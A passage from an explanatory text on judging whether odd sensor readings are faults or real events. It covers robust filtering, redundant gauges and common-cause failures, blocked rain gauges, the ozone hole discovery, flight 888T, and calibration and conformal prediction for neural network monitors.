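| 3 | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 ± 0.4 | 5.4 ± 1.2 |

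After one contradicting reading, the new filter moves its estimate less than the ordinary filter does, and its uncertainty doubles. The greater uncertainty lets the estimate move faster when the contradiction continues, and it overtakes the ordinary filter's estimate at the third reading.

In simulated tracking of a moving object, a filter that weights readings was the most accurate when only the measurements departed from the model. The method of Shen and colleagues did better when the object's motion departed from the model, especially when the object changed velocity abruptly. Their method has no settings to tune, but it ran 10 to 20 times slower than the ordinary filter, and its theoretical properties are not yet well understood. It is also designed to predict readings well, so if a gauge is stuck at 6.0 m, the filter will learn to predict 6.0 m even if the river is at a different level.

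In *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, Reimann and Reich (2026) developed another weakened update and found a critical trade-off between robustness and stability in simulations. A filter needs readings to correct its forecasts, so each reading it discounts leaves it more dependent on its model.

### What the theory covers

O'Hagan and Pericchi acknowledged that the proofs available in 2012 fell far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. The results were strongest for a single unknown quantity with errors of known size. Later work has filled part of the gap.

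When the scale of the errors is unknown, t distributions reject an outlier only partially. According to *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024), each outlier leaves behind a factor of σ^ν, where σ is that scale and ν is the t distribution's degrees of freedom. This factor moves the posterior towards larger values of σ, so an outlier that no longer shifts the estimate can still widen the estimate's margin of error. Complete rejection needs heavier tails, which Desgagné supplied in *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015). These densities match the normal in the middle, and their tails fall off roughly as 1/|z| divided by a power of log |z|.

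Other researchers extended the proofs to linear regression, which predicts a quantity from several inputs, as a river model does from rainfall and upstream levels. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) covers a wider family of regressions. The technical difficulty of earlier proofs had slowed research, so Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, gives a shorter proof that others can adapt.

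Gagnon's study of conflicting priors found a case that even Desgagné's tails don't resolve. If a prior is extremely narrow and its centre is only slightly wrong, as when a designer is far too sure of a prediction, the estimate stays at the prior's value. Gagnon proposes a density whose tails stay constant.

*Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025) proves that typical heavy-tailed models for several related measurements fail to reject outliers completely, and proposes one that rejects them completely under certain conditions. A designer who models ten correlated gauges with t distributions therefore can't assume that the guarantee for a single gauge still holds.

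## Checking against other sensors, and when the check is wrong

A second sensor can often show whether the river or the gauge has changed when the gauge's readings alone cannot, because a flood reaches both sensors while most faults affect only one. The comparison is less useful the more often the two sensors fail together or the second sensor is wrong.

### Redundancy and voting

Engineers call it redundancy when several sensors measure the same quantity. With two sensors, a monitor can detect a disagreement but can't identify which reading is wrong. With three, it can take a vote, usually by using the median. If three gauges read 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0 m, the median is 2.1 m, and it would still be 2.1 m if the highest gauge read 60 m.

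A median of three gauges tolerates one faulty gauge, and a median of five tolerates two. But if two of three gauges are stuck near 2.0 m during a real flood, the median will also be near 2.0 m, and the monitor will reject the only correct reading. If gauges fail independently and each develops 5 faults in 10,000 hours, the chance that two of three fail in the same hour is about 3 × 0.0005², or 0.75 in a million.

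Faults are not always independent. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause, such as lightning, a power cut, a bad batch of cables or a faulty software update, disables several sensors at once. Ice did this to the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 in 2009. If one fault in twenty disables all three gauges, the chance of losing the majority in a given hour is at least 25 in a million, more than thirty times the figure for independent faults.

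### A second gauge on the river

After the river gauge's smooth rise to 6.0 m, the odds were 6 to 1 in favor of a sensor fault over a novel event. Suppose a second gauge at a nearby bridge also reads high. If the event is real, the bridge gauge would read high with probability 0.9. If the first gauge is faulty and the river is normal, the bridge gauge can read high only if it is also faulty.

| Assumption about faults | Chance that the bridge gauge also reads high, given a fault | Likelihood ratio for a real event | New odds |
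|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0005 | 1,800 | 300 to 1 for a real event |
| One in twenty strikes both gauges | 0.05 | 18 | 3 to 1 for a real event |

The first row makes a fault look slightly more likely than it is, because it counts every fault in the bridge gauge as a high reading. A sluice release would also raise both gauges. With that explanation included, the probability that the water is really high is 99.8% if faults are independent and 83% if one in twenty is shared.

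Adding more gauges of the same kind doesn't help much. If the shared cause affects every gauge on the river, it is as likely to produce a hundred high readings as two. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, so the odds for a real event can't rise above 20 to 6, about 3.3 to 1.

Reliability engineers call the fraction of faults that are shared the beta factor, and it is hard to estimate because shared faults are rare. After the bridge gauge's reading, the odds in favor of a real event are 15 to 1 if the beta factor is one in a hundred, but only 1.5 to 1 if it is one in ten. A log of twenty faults, one of them shared, is compatible with either value.

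Shared causes matter much less when the gauges disagree. If the bridge gauge reads a normal level, the odds in favor of a fault, previously 6 to 1, rise to 60 to 1 if faults are independent and to 57 to 1 if one in twenty is shared.

### Checks by physical relation

A monitor can also compare sensors that measure different quantities, if a physical law connects them. Suppose a landslide has backed the river up over a reach 1 km long and 30 m wide. A rise of 4.0 m there takes 120,000 cubic metres of water, so the river must deliver at least 50 cubic metres a second to cause it in forty minutes. If a flow meter upstream shows only 10, too little water has arrived to cause that rise.

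A flow meter and a float gauge are less likely to fail from the same cause than two float gauges are. But this check assumes that the flow meter is right, that no large tributary joins below it, and that the flooded reach is about as big as the engineer supposed. If the water backed up for only 200 m, 10 cubic metres a second would be enough.

### Blocked rain gauges

Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied a fault that is very hard to detect from one sensor's readings. When dust or debris blocks a rain gauge's funnel, the gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading in most places. A check for impossible values can't catch this. Comparing the gauge with others can, but only when it rains, and rain may fall at one station and miss another a few kilometres away.

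The problem arose in the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO), a network of more than 700 weather stations in a region that lacks weather radar. Tematelewo compared four existing methods:

- The FZ-filter takes the median of the neighbouring gauges. If that median shows rain on a set number of days while the gauge itself keeps reporting zero, the filter declares the gauge blocked.
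- Kernel regression predicts each gauge from an average of the others, giving nearer gauges more weight.
- A joint Gaussian model learns how rainfall varies together across the whole network and predicts each gauge from all the rest.
- The conditional mixture model, in use at TAHMO since 2019, predicts whether it rained at a gauge and how much, using up to five neighbours within 100 km.

The tests used carefully checked data from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya. Tematelewo simulated blockages by replacing a gauge's readings with zeros, then measured the average number of days before each method raised an alarm. The comparison included only settings that missed at most 5% of blocked gauges and kept the false-alarm rate below a limit. One chapter of the thesis defines that rate as the share of alarms that are false, and another defines it as the share of working gauges that raise an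 alarm, so the limits are best read as a rough guide.

With 15% of the gauges blocked at random places and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the conditional mixture model took 23 days in Oklahoma, kernel regression took 63 and the joint Gaussian model took 66. In Kenya, where rain is less frequent and more local, the conditional mixture model and kernel regression both took 51 days, and the joint Gaussian model could not meet the limits. The FZ-filter's median vote failed to meet the limits in either network.

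Nearby gauges provided much of the evidence. In another Oklahoma test, ignoring all neighbours within 10 km raised the conditional mixture model's delay from 27 days to 74. But a single dust storm is likely to block a gauge and its nearby neighbours together. Once more than half of a gauge's neighbours are blocked, their median is zero, so the FZ-filter records a dry day and detects nothing.

#### Joint diagnosis

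All four methods judge each gauge separately and treat the others as sound. Tematelewo proposed methods that judge the whole network together. In two of them, every gauge starts with a trust weight θ of 1. The kernel version predicts gauge *i* as

prediction = sum of (θⱼ × κᵢⱼ × rainⱼ) / sum of (θⱼ × κᵢⱼ)

where the sums run over all other gauges *j*, and κᵢⱼ falls with the distance between the two. The program lowers θ for gauges whose readings fit their predictions badly, then predicts again and repeats this until the weights settle.

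Suppose a blocked gauge and its four blocked neighbours, each with κ = 1, all read zero, while two working gauges farther away, each with κ = 0.2, report 10 mm of rain. The first prediction for the middle gauge is 0.9 mm, close to its reading. The blocked neighbours are at the edge of the cluster, next to working gauges, so their weights fall sooner than the middle gauge's. If they fall to 0.6, the prediction for the middle gauge rises to 1.4 mm and its reading of zero fits less well.

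The joint Gaussian version works similarly, but it reduces a suspect gauge's influence by increasing its assumed variance. The table gives the average delay in days for clusters of blocked gauges in Oklahoma, with a false-alarm limit of 10%. A dash means the method couldn't meet the limits.

| Method | 3 gauges, inside the network | 5, inside | 8, inside | 3, at the edge | 5, at the edge | 8, at the edge |
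|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mixture | 37 | 46 | – | 82 | 60 | – |
| Kernel regression | 76 | 70 | 74 | – | 55 | – |
| Joint diagnosis with kernel regression | 43 | 45 | 70 | – | 53 | – |
| Gaussian model | 57 | 52 | 54 | 75 | 62 | 67 |
| Joint diagnosis with Gaussian model | 67 | 44 | 42 | 60 | 46 | 50 |

Comparing the two Gaussian rows isolates the effect of joint diagnosis. Joint diagnosis was 12 days faster for eight blocked gauges inside the network and 17 days faster for eight at the edge, but 10 days slower for three inside. The conditional mixture model was the fastest for three gauges inside the network but failed for eight, because most of the five neighbouring gauges it uses were then blocked too. Tematelewo therefore recommends running it alongside the joint methods and raising an alarm if any method finds a fault.

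Joint diagnosis still needs working gauges nearby. At the edge of the Kenyan network, no method met even a 20% false-alarm limit for clusters of four or five gauges. The simulated gauges were completely blocked from the first day, so slow or partial clogging could take longer to detect.

A third joint method searches for the smallest set of gauges whose failure would explain every contradiction. In a made-up network of five gauges, two different pairs explained the readings equally well, and choosing between them required rechecking the rainfall amounts. The method could not meet the limits for any cluster in the table. Preferring the smallest set also makes sense only if a few faults are more likely than many, which may not be true after a dust storm.

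These joint methods don't require a description of how a gauge fails, so they can detect unfamiliar faults. However, a real event can also look like a fault if it is too local to reach the neighbouring gauges.

### The ozone hole

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole involved a different failure, in which the trusted check was wrong and the suspect instrument was right. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, measured the total ozone above each location in Dobson units. One hundred units correspond to a 1 mm layer of pure ozone at standard temperature and pressure. Models at the time predicted a worldwide ozone loss of only about 1% a decade.

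Because computers were slow, processing of the satellite's data ran about nine months behind, and the data for October 1983 reached the team at Goddard Space Flight Center in mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data, give the month as June in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), but McPeters gave it as July in an account printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The software flagged an unusual number of Antarctic values as too low.

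The team first suspected the instrument, which had outlived its one-year design life and whose optics had already degraded, but they soon ruled out a fault. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt notes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that the satellite's values outside the polar region were normal. That is evidence against a general malfunction, although noise affects these measurements more when the sun is low, as it is over Antarctica in October.

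The team then looked for ground measurements. The only suitable data in the international archive came from a spectrophotometer at the South Pole station, which they had long trusted for checking satellites. It measured about 300 units where the satellite measured less than 180. The station's values were also normal for the season, so the satellite appeared to be wrong.

The station's observations from October to December 1983 were worthless because they had been taken at the wrong wavelengths. The group responsible for the station published the correction in 1986. The NASA team was next able to check its readings in October 1984, when the station sent it new data directly. These agreed with the satellite data, and in December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August. In May 1985, before the conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin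 of the British Antarctic Survey reported large ozone losses over their station at Halley Bay.

Some invented numbers show why the South Pole data mattered so much. Suppose that, after clearing the instrument, the team considered a real drop and a satellite error equally likely, and expected the station to report a normal value in only 1% of real drops. The station's normal reading would then make a satellite error 100 times as likely as a real drop. If they had expected the station to miss 10% of real drops, a satellite error would have been only 10 times as likely. A check's reliability limits how strong its evidence can be, and people have little reason to question a check that reports the value they expected.

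#### The popular version

According to McPeters, NASA's software flagged questionable values but never deleted them, and the team noticed the sudden increase in flags. The usual version of the story is that the software threw out the low readings and nobody noticed until the British paper appeared. McPeters traced that version to a television interview in which a colleague who was not then working on the processing gave a wrong answer. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who printed McPeters's account in the IMS Bulletin, had heard the story told as a warning against robust statistics, which reduce the influence of extreme readings.

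Bhartia and McPeters add, from memory, that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The abstract of December 1984 is firm evidence that the team knew of the low values five months before the British paper. Farman, however, said in an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's article that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data without anybody looking, but he accepted that NASA knew of the low values before his paper came out.

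The team's two accounts differ on why the software raised the flags. According to the 1990 account, the software flagged values below 180 units, a limit chosen because nobody had reliably measured less before 1983. The 2018 paper instead attributes the flags to a limit in how the software calculated total ozone from the satellite's measurements. The software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, covering totals from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process values far outside that range.

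Both descriptions could be true, since 180 lies below the lowest profile. But a limit based on past observations flags a value as implausible, while one based on the profiles means that the model has no sound way to compute the value, even if it is plausible. Removing the 180-unit flag would not have given the model the profiles it lacked, so the team extended them downwards by extrapolating from those for 200 and 250 units. Maps made later with correct profiles showed much the same pattern.

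The accounts also give different reasons for going ahead. McPeters's 1990 letter mentions only a careful evaluation that found nothing wrong with the satellite data, while the 2018 paper credits the new South Pole readings.

Flags over Antarctica had attracted attention before. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting where the software failed on 1970 and 1971 data from an earlier satellite. Many of the failures were over Antarctica, and as he remembers it, one reason for failure was ozone below about 200 units. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour at a meeting in 1978 without resolving it. Kleespies regards the plot as an early sign of ozone destruction. That is doubtful, because Bhartia and McPeters point out that values near 200 had appeared since 1970 and were not surprising in themselves, whereas the decline over the years was new.

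Better communication might have shortened the delay. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre to ask whether satellites confirmed values of about 200 units at Halley Bay. Wallops did not handle the satellite data, and Goddard had not yet processed it. Halley Bay's readings were not in the archive the Goddard team consulted in 1984, so the team did not know that a correct second check existed.

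### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea off southern France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage*, in 2010.

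The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers normally intervene before that happens. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft with water without covering the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude. According to investigation extracts in Albright's case study, the sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

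Those values agreed and were normal for cruising flight, and the aircraft's monitoring gave no warning. Later, the crew slowed down to demonstrate the protections against stalling, and waited for the computers to intervene. The protections never operated because two sensors were stuck at a safe angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots and about 2,900 feet, and the flight recording ended 62 seconds later.

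The official findings quoted by Albright attribute the loss of the protections to the blockage of sensors 1 and 2 at nearly the same angle. They infer from the timing of the stall warning that sensor 3 was working at that moment. People sometimes describe this as two frozen sensors outvoting a working one, which is partly supported by the findings, but they do not describe a vote in which the computers rejected sensor 3. Sensor 3's signal evidently still reached the stall warning, so the aircraft had not discarded it for every purpose.

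The security company Pen Test Partners describes an incident in which an Airbus A321, a closely related aircraft, lost about 4,000 feet before landing safely. The A321 has three such sensors and a voting algorithm, which makes the usual description of flight 888T plausible but doesn't establish it.

The beta-factor calculation applies however the computers combined the signals. One careless rinse made it likely that more than one sensor would fail in the same way. If faults had been independent, two sensors would have been extremely unlikely to stick within two minutes of each other at nearly the same angle, so their agreement would have been strong evidence that both worked.

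A physical check did detect the problem. In level flight, the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, so one computer estimated the weight from the speed and the angle of attack. Another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the two estimates diverged, the cockpit display showed "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The message was about weight, so the crew would have needed several more steps to work out that the angle sensors might be faulty.

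The demonstration tested whether the protections worked, and doing it so low was dangerous. Airbus's manual for such flights specified 14,000 feet, but this crew began at about 3,000. Higher up, they would have had far more room to recover when the protections failed to operate.

### Active tests

When the available readings are inconclusive, a monitoring system can gather new evidence. It can run a self-test, in which the gauge's electronics measure a known signal, or check a different kind of instrument, such as a camera. The operator can also send someone to look. An active test can reveal faults that ordinary readings don't show. For example, a technician can find a blockage in a rain gauge on a dry day by pouring in a measured amount of water.

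The useful test is the one whose result would be most different under the competing explanations. Suppose the river has no bridge gauge, so the probabilities remain 79% for a sensor fault, 13% for a novel event and 8% for a sluice release. The chance that the water is really high is 21%. The operator has three quick tests available:

- A self-test detects 60% of faults and wrongly fails 1% of working gauges.
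- A camera shows high water 95% of the time when the river is high and 2% of the time when it isn't.
- The sluice keeper can say for certain whether the sluice is open.

| Test | Result | Chance of this result | Probability that the river is high afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Fails | 48% | 0.4% |
| Self-test | Passes | 52% | 40% |
| Camera | High water | 22% | 93% |
| Camera | Normal water | 78% | 1.3% |
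| Call to the keeper | Sluice open | 8% | 99% |
| Call to the keeper | Sluice closed | 92% | 14% |

A standard way to rank tests is by how much they reduce uncertainty on average. If *p* is the probability that the river is high, the uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is zero bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. It is 0.74 bits before any test. Averaged over the possible results, the camera reduces it by 0.58 bits, the self-test by 0.21 and the telephone call by 0.19. The camera is the best choice if all three take equally long.

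The ranking can change once the system accounts for the operator's decision. Suppose the operator would warn the public whenever the chance of high water exceeds 10%. Calling the keeper would leave that chance at either 14% or 99%, so the operator would issue a warning either way, though the call is still useful for finding the cause. A failed self-test would lower the chance to 0.4%, so running the self-test could change the decision.

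An inspection at the river bank would settle almost all of the uncertainty, but if the drive takes forty minutes, the operator may have to send someone and act on what the camera shows before they arrive. Needless visits also cost money, which is why TAHMO needs a low false-alarm rate.

A test should also share as few causes of failure as possible with the sensor. An electronic self-test won't detect a jammed float or a stilling well full of silt, however many times it is run. A camera avoids those problems but may fail in the dark or during the same power cut as the gauge. In Oklahoma, technicians compare rain gauges with real-time weather radar, which dust in a funnel cannot affect. Tematelewo reports that they find blocked gauges quickly and with few false alarms. TAHMO compares its readings with satellite data only once a quarter, so a blockage can go undetected for about 90 days.

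## Keeping stated confidence accurate outside the training data

Once a monitor has compared the explanations and checked other sensors, it reports a probability, such as a 79% chance that the gauge is faulty. An operator can rely on that probability only if the monitor is well calibrated. Engineers can measure calibration and correct the probabilities using past cases, but these tend to be a poor guide when a reading is extreme.

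### Measuring calibration

A monitor is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p*,

P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p

Suppose a monitor has raised 200 alarms and given each a probability of being a sensor fault, and engineers have since established every cause.

| Stated probability of a fault | Alarms | Actual faults | Share that were faults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% | 2 points |
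| 50% | 50 | 22 | 44% | 6 points |
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points |

The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps, weighting each row by its share of the cases:

sum over rows of (cases in row / all cases) × |share true − stated confidence|

Here it is 8 percentage points, most of it from overconfidence in the last row.

Real systems state many different probabilities, so engineers first group them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Merging the first two rows above would lower the error to 7 points, because the stated confidence is too low in one row and too high in the other. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that the measure is sensitive to small test sets. With ten claims at 90%, even a perfectly calibrated monitor has a 61% chance of showing a gap of 10 points or more.

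The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, needs no bins. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q* and the monitor states *p*, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

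Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the monitor does best by stating the true probability. When *q* is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 100% gives 0.20 and stating 50% gives 0.25. A score based on the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome would reward exaggeration, because stating 80% would give an expected score of 0.32 and stating 100% would give 0.20.

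Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest probabilities get the best expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two rules differ most for extreme claims. When a false claim's stated confidence rises from 99% to 99.9999%, its Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, while its log score rises from 4.6 to 13.8. The log score is therefore better for detecting a monitor that treats nearly impossible events as impossible.

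Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a system can be calibrated by always stating the overall frequency. Suppose half of all alarms are sensor faults. One monitor assigns every alarm a 50% probability of being a fault. Another assigns 90% to half of them and 10% to the rest, and both figures prove correct. Both monitors have a calibration error of zero, but only the second helps an operator decide which gauge to inspect. Its Brier score is 0.09, against 0.25 for the first.

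### Temperature scaling

The softmax probabilities of a neural network are often too high. In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that a simple correction called *temperature scaling* works well on familiar data. It divides every logit by the same number T:

probability of label k = exp(logit k / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all labels

For the earlier logits of 5, 1 and 0, T = 2 lowers the top label's probability from 0.98 to 0.82. Engineers choose the T that gives the best log score on labelled examples they kept out of training. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network's accuracy does not change.

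*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a typical result for images like those in the training data. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 4.16% to 1.14% for one network trained on a standard set of small photographs.

Lehmann and colleagues added a simple classifier to each of 16 pretrained image networks and tested them on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They degraded the images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, but confidence did not fall nearly as far. Temperature scaling did not reduce the calibration error, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others.

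The correction failed because the team chose T from 400 clear images and used the same value for every later image. This follows ordinary practice, since nobody has labelled examples of a fault that hasn't happened yet. A network's calibration on clear images also barely predicted its calibration under cloud. When the 16 networks were ranked by calibration in each condition, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

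Simulated sensor noise was more damaging than cloud. At the third noise level, accuracy averaged 15%, and 7 of the 16 networks had calibration errors above 0.6. This noise resembles the "erratic" fault of a river gauge, so a network's confidence may be least reliable when the instrument is failing.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes shifts that change how an input looks from those that remove information about the answer. Complete cloud cover removes information about the land below. If ten kinds of land are equally common, a classifier that sees only cloud should give each a probability of 10%, but choosing T on clear images can't ensure that it will.

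One fix is to include some unfamiliar images when choosing T. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including medical scans and wildlife photographs, and tested them on real changes of scanner, laboratory method or location. To choose T, they added about one close-up photograph of a texture for every ten familiar images. Among single networks, those calibrated this way did best on the changed data, even for reading mammograms, a task unrelated to the textures.

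The gain often came with worse calibration on familiar data. A higher temperature lowers confidence on every input, which would explain the trade-off. The shifts in this study could occur in routine hospital work, so the result is weak evidence about a gauge reading far outside its record.

### Ensembles of networks

An *ensemble* averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. If three networks give "sensor fault" probabilities of 98%, 55% and 40%, the ensemble's probability is 64%. Networks that give similar probabilities for familiar inputs may give different ones for unfamiliar inputs, so averaging lowers the stated confidence on unfamiliar inputs, where it should be lower.

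In the older benchmark studies that *Explicit Abstention Knobs* reviews, ensembles worked better than corrections applied after training. In a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles stayed calibrated when the data shifted, while those corrections fell short. Newer results are mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and changed data, whatever other correction they used. In Lehmann and colleagues' test, ensembles of five helped only partly at the third level of cloud. For one network, the ensemble lowered calibration error by 0.026 at that level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

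The two studies' designs probably explain part of this difference. Roschewitz and colleagues combined whole networks from a pool with several architectures. The five members of Lehmann and colleagues' ensemble shared all their image features and differed only in the final classifier. If cloud makes two kinds of land look alike in those features, all five members share the mistake. This is a common-cause failure. Networks that share no parts can also have one if they were trained on the same incomplete data.

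Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on changed data, while scaling after averaging was better on familiar data. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling first can also change which label wins. Adding texture photographs, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse.

### Separating noise from ignorance

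A monitor's prediction can be uncertain because the river is turbulent or because the training data included no similar conditions. *Epistemic Deep Learning* calls the first kind *aleatoric uncertainty*, the irreducible randomness in the data, and the second *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited or biased training data. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

Bayesian methods represent epistemic uncertainty by keeping many possible versions of the model, each weighted by how well it fits the data. An exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so engineers approximate it. In a method that Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, called Monte Carlo dropout, the system repeats a prediction many times with different units of the network switched off at random. An ensemble can serve the same purpose. If each version predicts a level and a noise variance, then

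total variance = average noise variance + variance of the predicted levels

Suppose five versions of the river model each have a noise standard deviation of 0.2 m. In ordinary weather they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 m, and the total standard deviation is 0.21 m, nearly all of it from noise. After unfamiliar rainfall they predict 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0 m, and the total rises to 1.02 m, nearly all of it from disagreement among the versions. A reading of 6.0 m is then 3.4 standard deviations from the average prediction of 2.5 m, whereas it would be 20 from the original prediction of 2.0 m if only the noise were counted.

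The second term measures disagreement among the versions the designer included. If none of them accounts for sluices, all five may predict 2.0 m during a release, and the calculation will show almost no ignorance.

Lehmann and colleagues tested one Bayesian approximation, replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). This change roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. An operator would get less accurate confidence on most days and better, though still poor, confidence on the worst ones.

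### Conformal prediction step by step

*Conformal prediction* surrounds each prediction with an interval whose width comes from past errors, rather than trying to correct the model's own probabilities. For example, an engineer could use it to produce intervals meant to contain the river level 90% of the time.

1. Set aside 99 past hours that played no part in training the model.
2. For each hour, calculate the residual and ignore its sign.
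3. Sort the 99 residuals from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.35 m.
5. For the next hour, report the prediction plus or minus 0.35 m. If the model predicts 2.0 m, the interval runs from 1.65 to 2.35 m.

With *n* past residuals and an allowed error rate α, the general rule is to take the residual in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

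The method guarantees that

P(next reading lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

provided the past and new cases are *exchangeable*, which means that their joint probability would be the same in any order. If so, the new residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument doesn't assume normal errors or a good model. A bad model simply has larger residuals and gets wider intervals.

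The 90% coverage (the share of readings inside their intervals) is an average over all the sets of 99 hours the engineer might have drawn. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage for a single set. In this example, the actual coverage could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%, depending on which hours the engineer drew.

Intervals can also meet the guarantee while failing in unusual conditions. Suppose a gauge makes 1,000 readings, 10 of them during a new kind of flood. If the intervals contain 900 of the other 990 readings and none of the 10 flood readings, overall coverage is still 90%. Pasche and colleagues explain that guaranteeing 90% coverage under every set of conditions generally requires further assumptions. Designers can at least measure coverage separately for the conditions that matter. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification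 of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) does this for outcomes above the 95th percentile for their place and date.

The second weakness concerns how surprising a reading can seem. The usual measure is the conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of past residuals at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

Conformal prediction doesn't extrapolate, so it avoids the unreliable figures that a normal curve gives for extreme readings. With 99 past residuals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. If the largest past residual was 0.5 m, readings of 2.6 m and 6.0 m both get a p-value of 0.01. Some versions break ties with a random number, which can make the p-value smaller, but regardless of how extreme the reading is.

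For the same reason, an engineer who asks for 99.5% coverage from 99 past cases gets an infinitely wide interval. A finite interval with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 past cases, which is more than a year of hourly readings.

### Extending the intervals to extremes

Pasche and colleagues make finite intervals possible at such levels by fitting a curve to the largest past scores. They use the generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the tails of many distributions above a high threshold. Suppose 5% of a model's residuals exceed 0.4 m, and the curve has a scale of 0.1 m and a shape parameter ξ. The residual that the model should exceed with probability α is

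0.4 + (0.1/ξ) × [(0.05/α)^ξ − 1]

For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 1.6 m if ξ is 0.2 and 3.2 m if ξ is 0.4. A few dozen large residuals aren't always enough to tell those two values of ξ apart, so Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of the result's confidence interval instead of the best estimate.

The method was tested on forecasts of the flow of the river Aare at Bern, with ten years of daily data for calibration and the following 38 years for testing. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals at the two highest confidence levels. The new method's intervals were finite and met their coverage targets at every level for every forecasting model. At the 99.99% level, the flow should have fallen outside its interval on only about 1.4 days in the whole test period, which is too few to check coverage precisely.

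The team left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed substantially. The test therefore shows that the method can handle rare floods on a river that otherwise behaves as before. If a landslide dammed the channel, the forecast errors might not follow the tail of past errors.

### Adaptive widths and reweighting

Fixed-width intervals are too wide on calm days and too narrow in storms. *Conformalised quantile regression* starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit for each hour. It scores past hours by how far the reading fell outside those limits, with a negative score for a reading inside, and uses the scores to set one distance by which to move both limits. For example, if the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.1 m, both limits move outward by 0.1 m. A predicted range of 1.8 to 2.2 m on a calm day becomes 1.7 to 2.3 m, and a range of 2.5 to 4.5 m in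 a storm becomes 2.4 to 4.6 m.

These intervals fit individual conditions better only if the model correctly identifies which conditions are hard to predict. It learned to do this from the training data, so it may give a narrow interval for a new kind of event.

A change in the mix of conditions can also break the overall coverage guarantee. Suppose the intervals cover 60% of readings in storms and 93% in calm weather, and storms make up a tenth of the past hours. Overall coverage is about 90%, but it falls to about 77% in a month when half the hours are stormy. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) illustrates coverage that is too low in one environment and too high in another.

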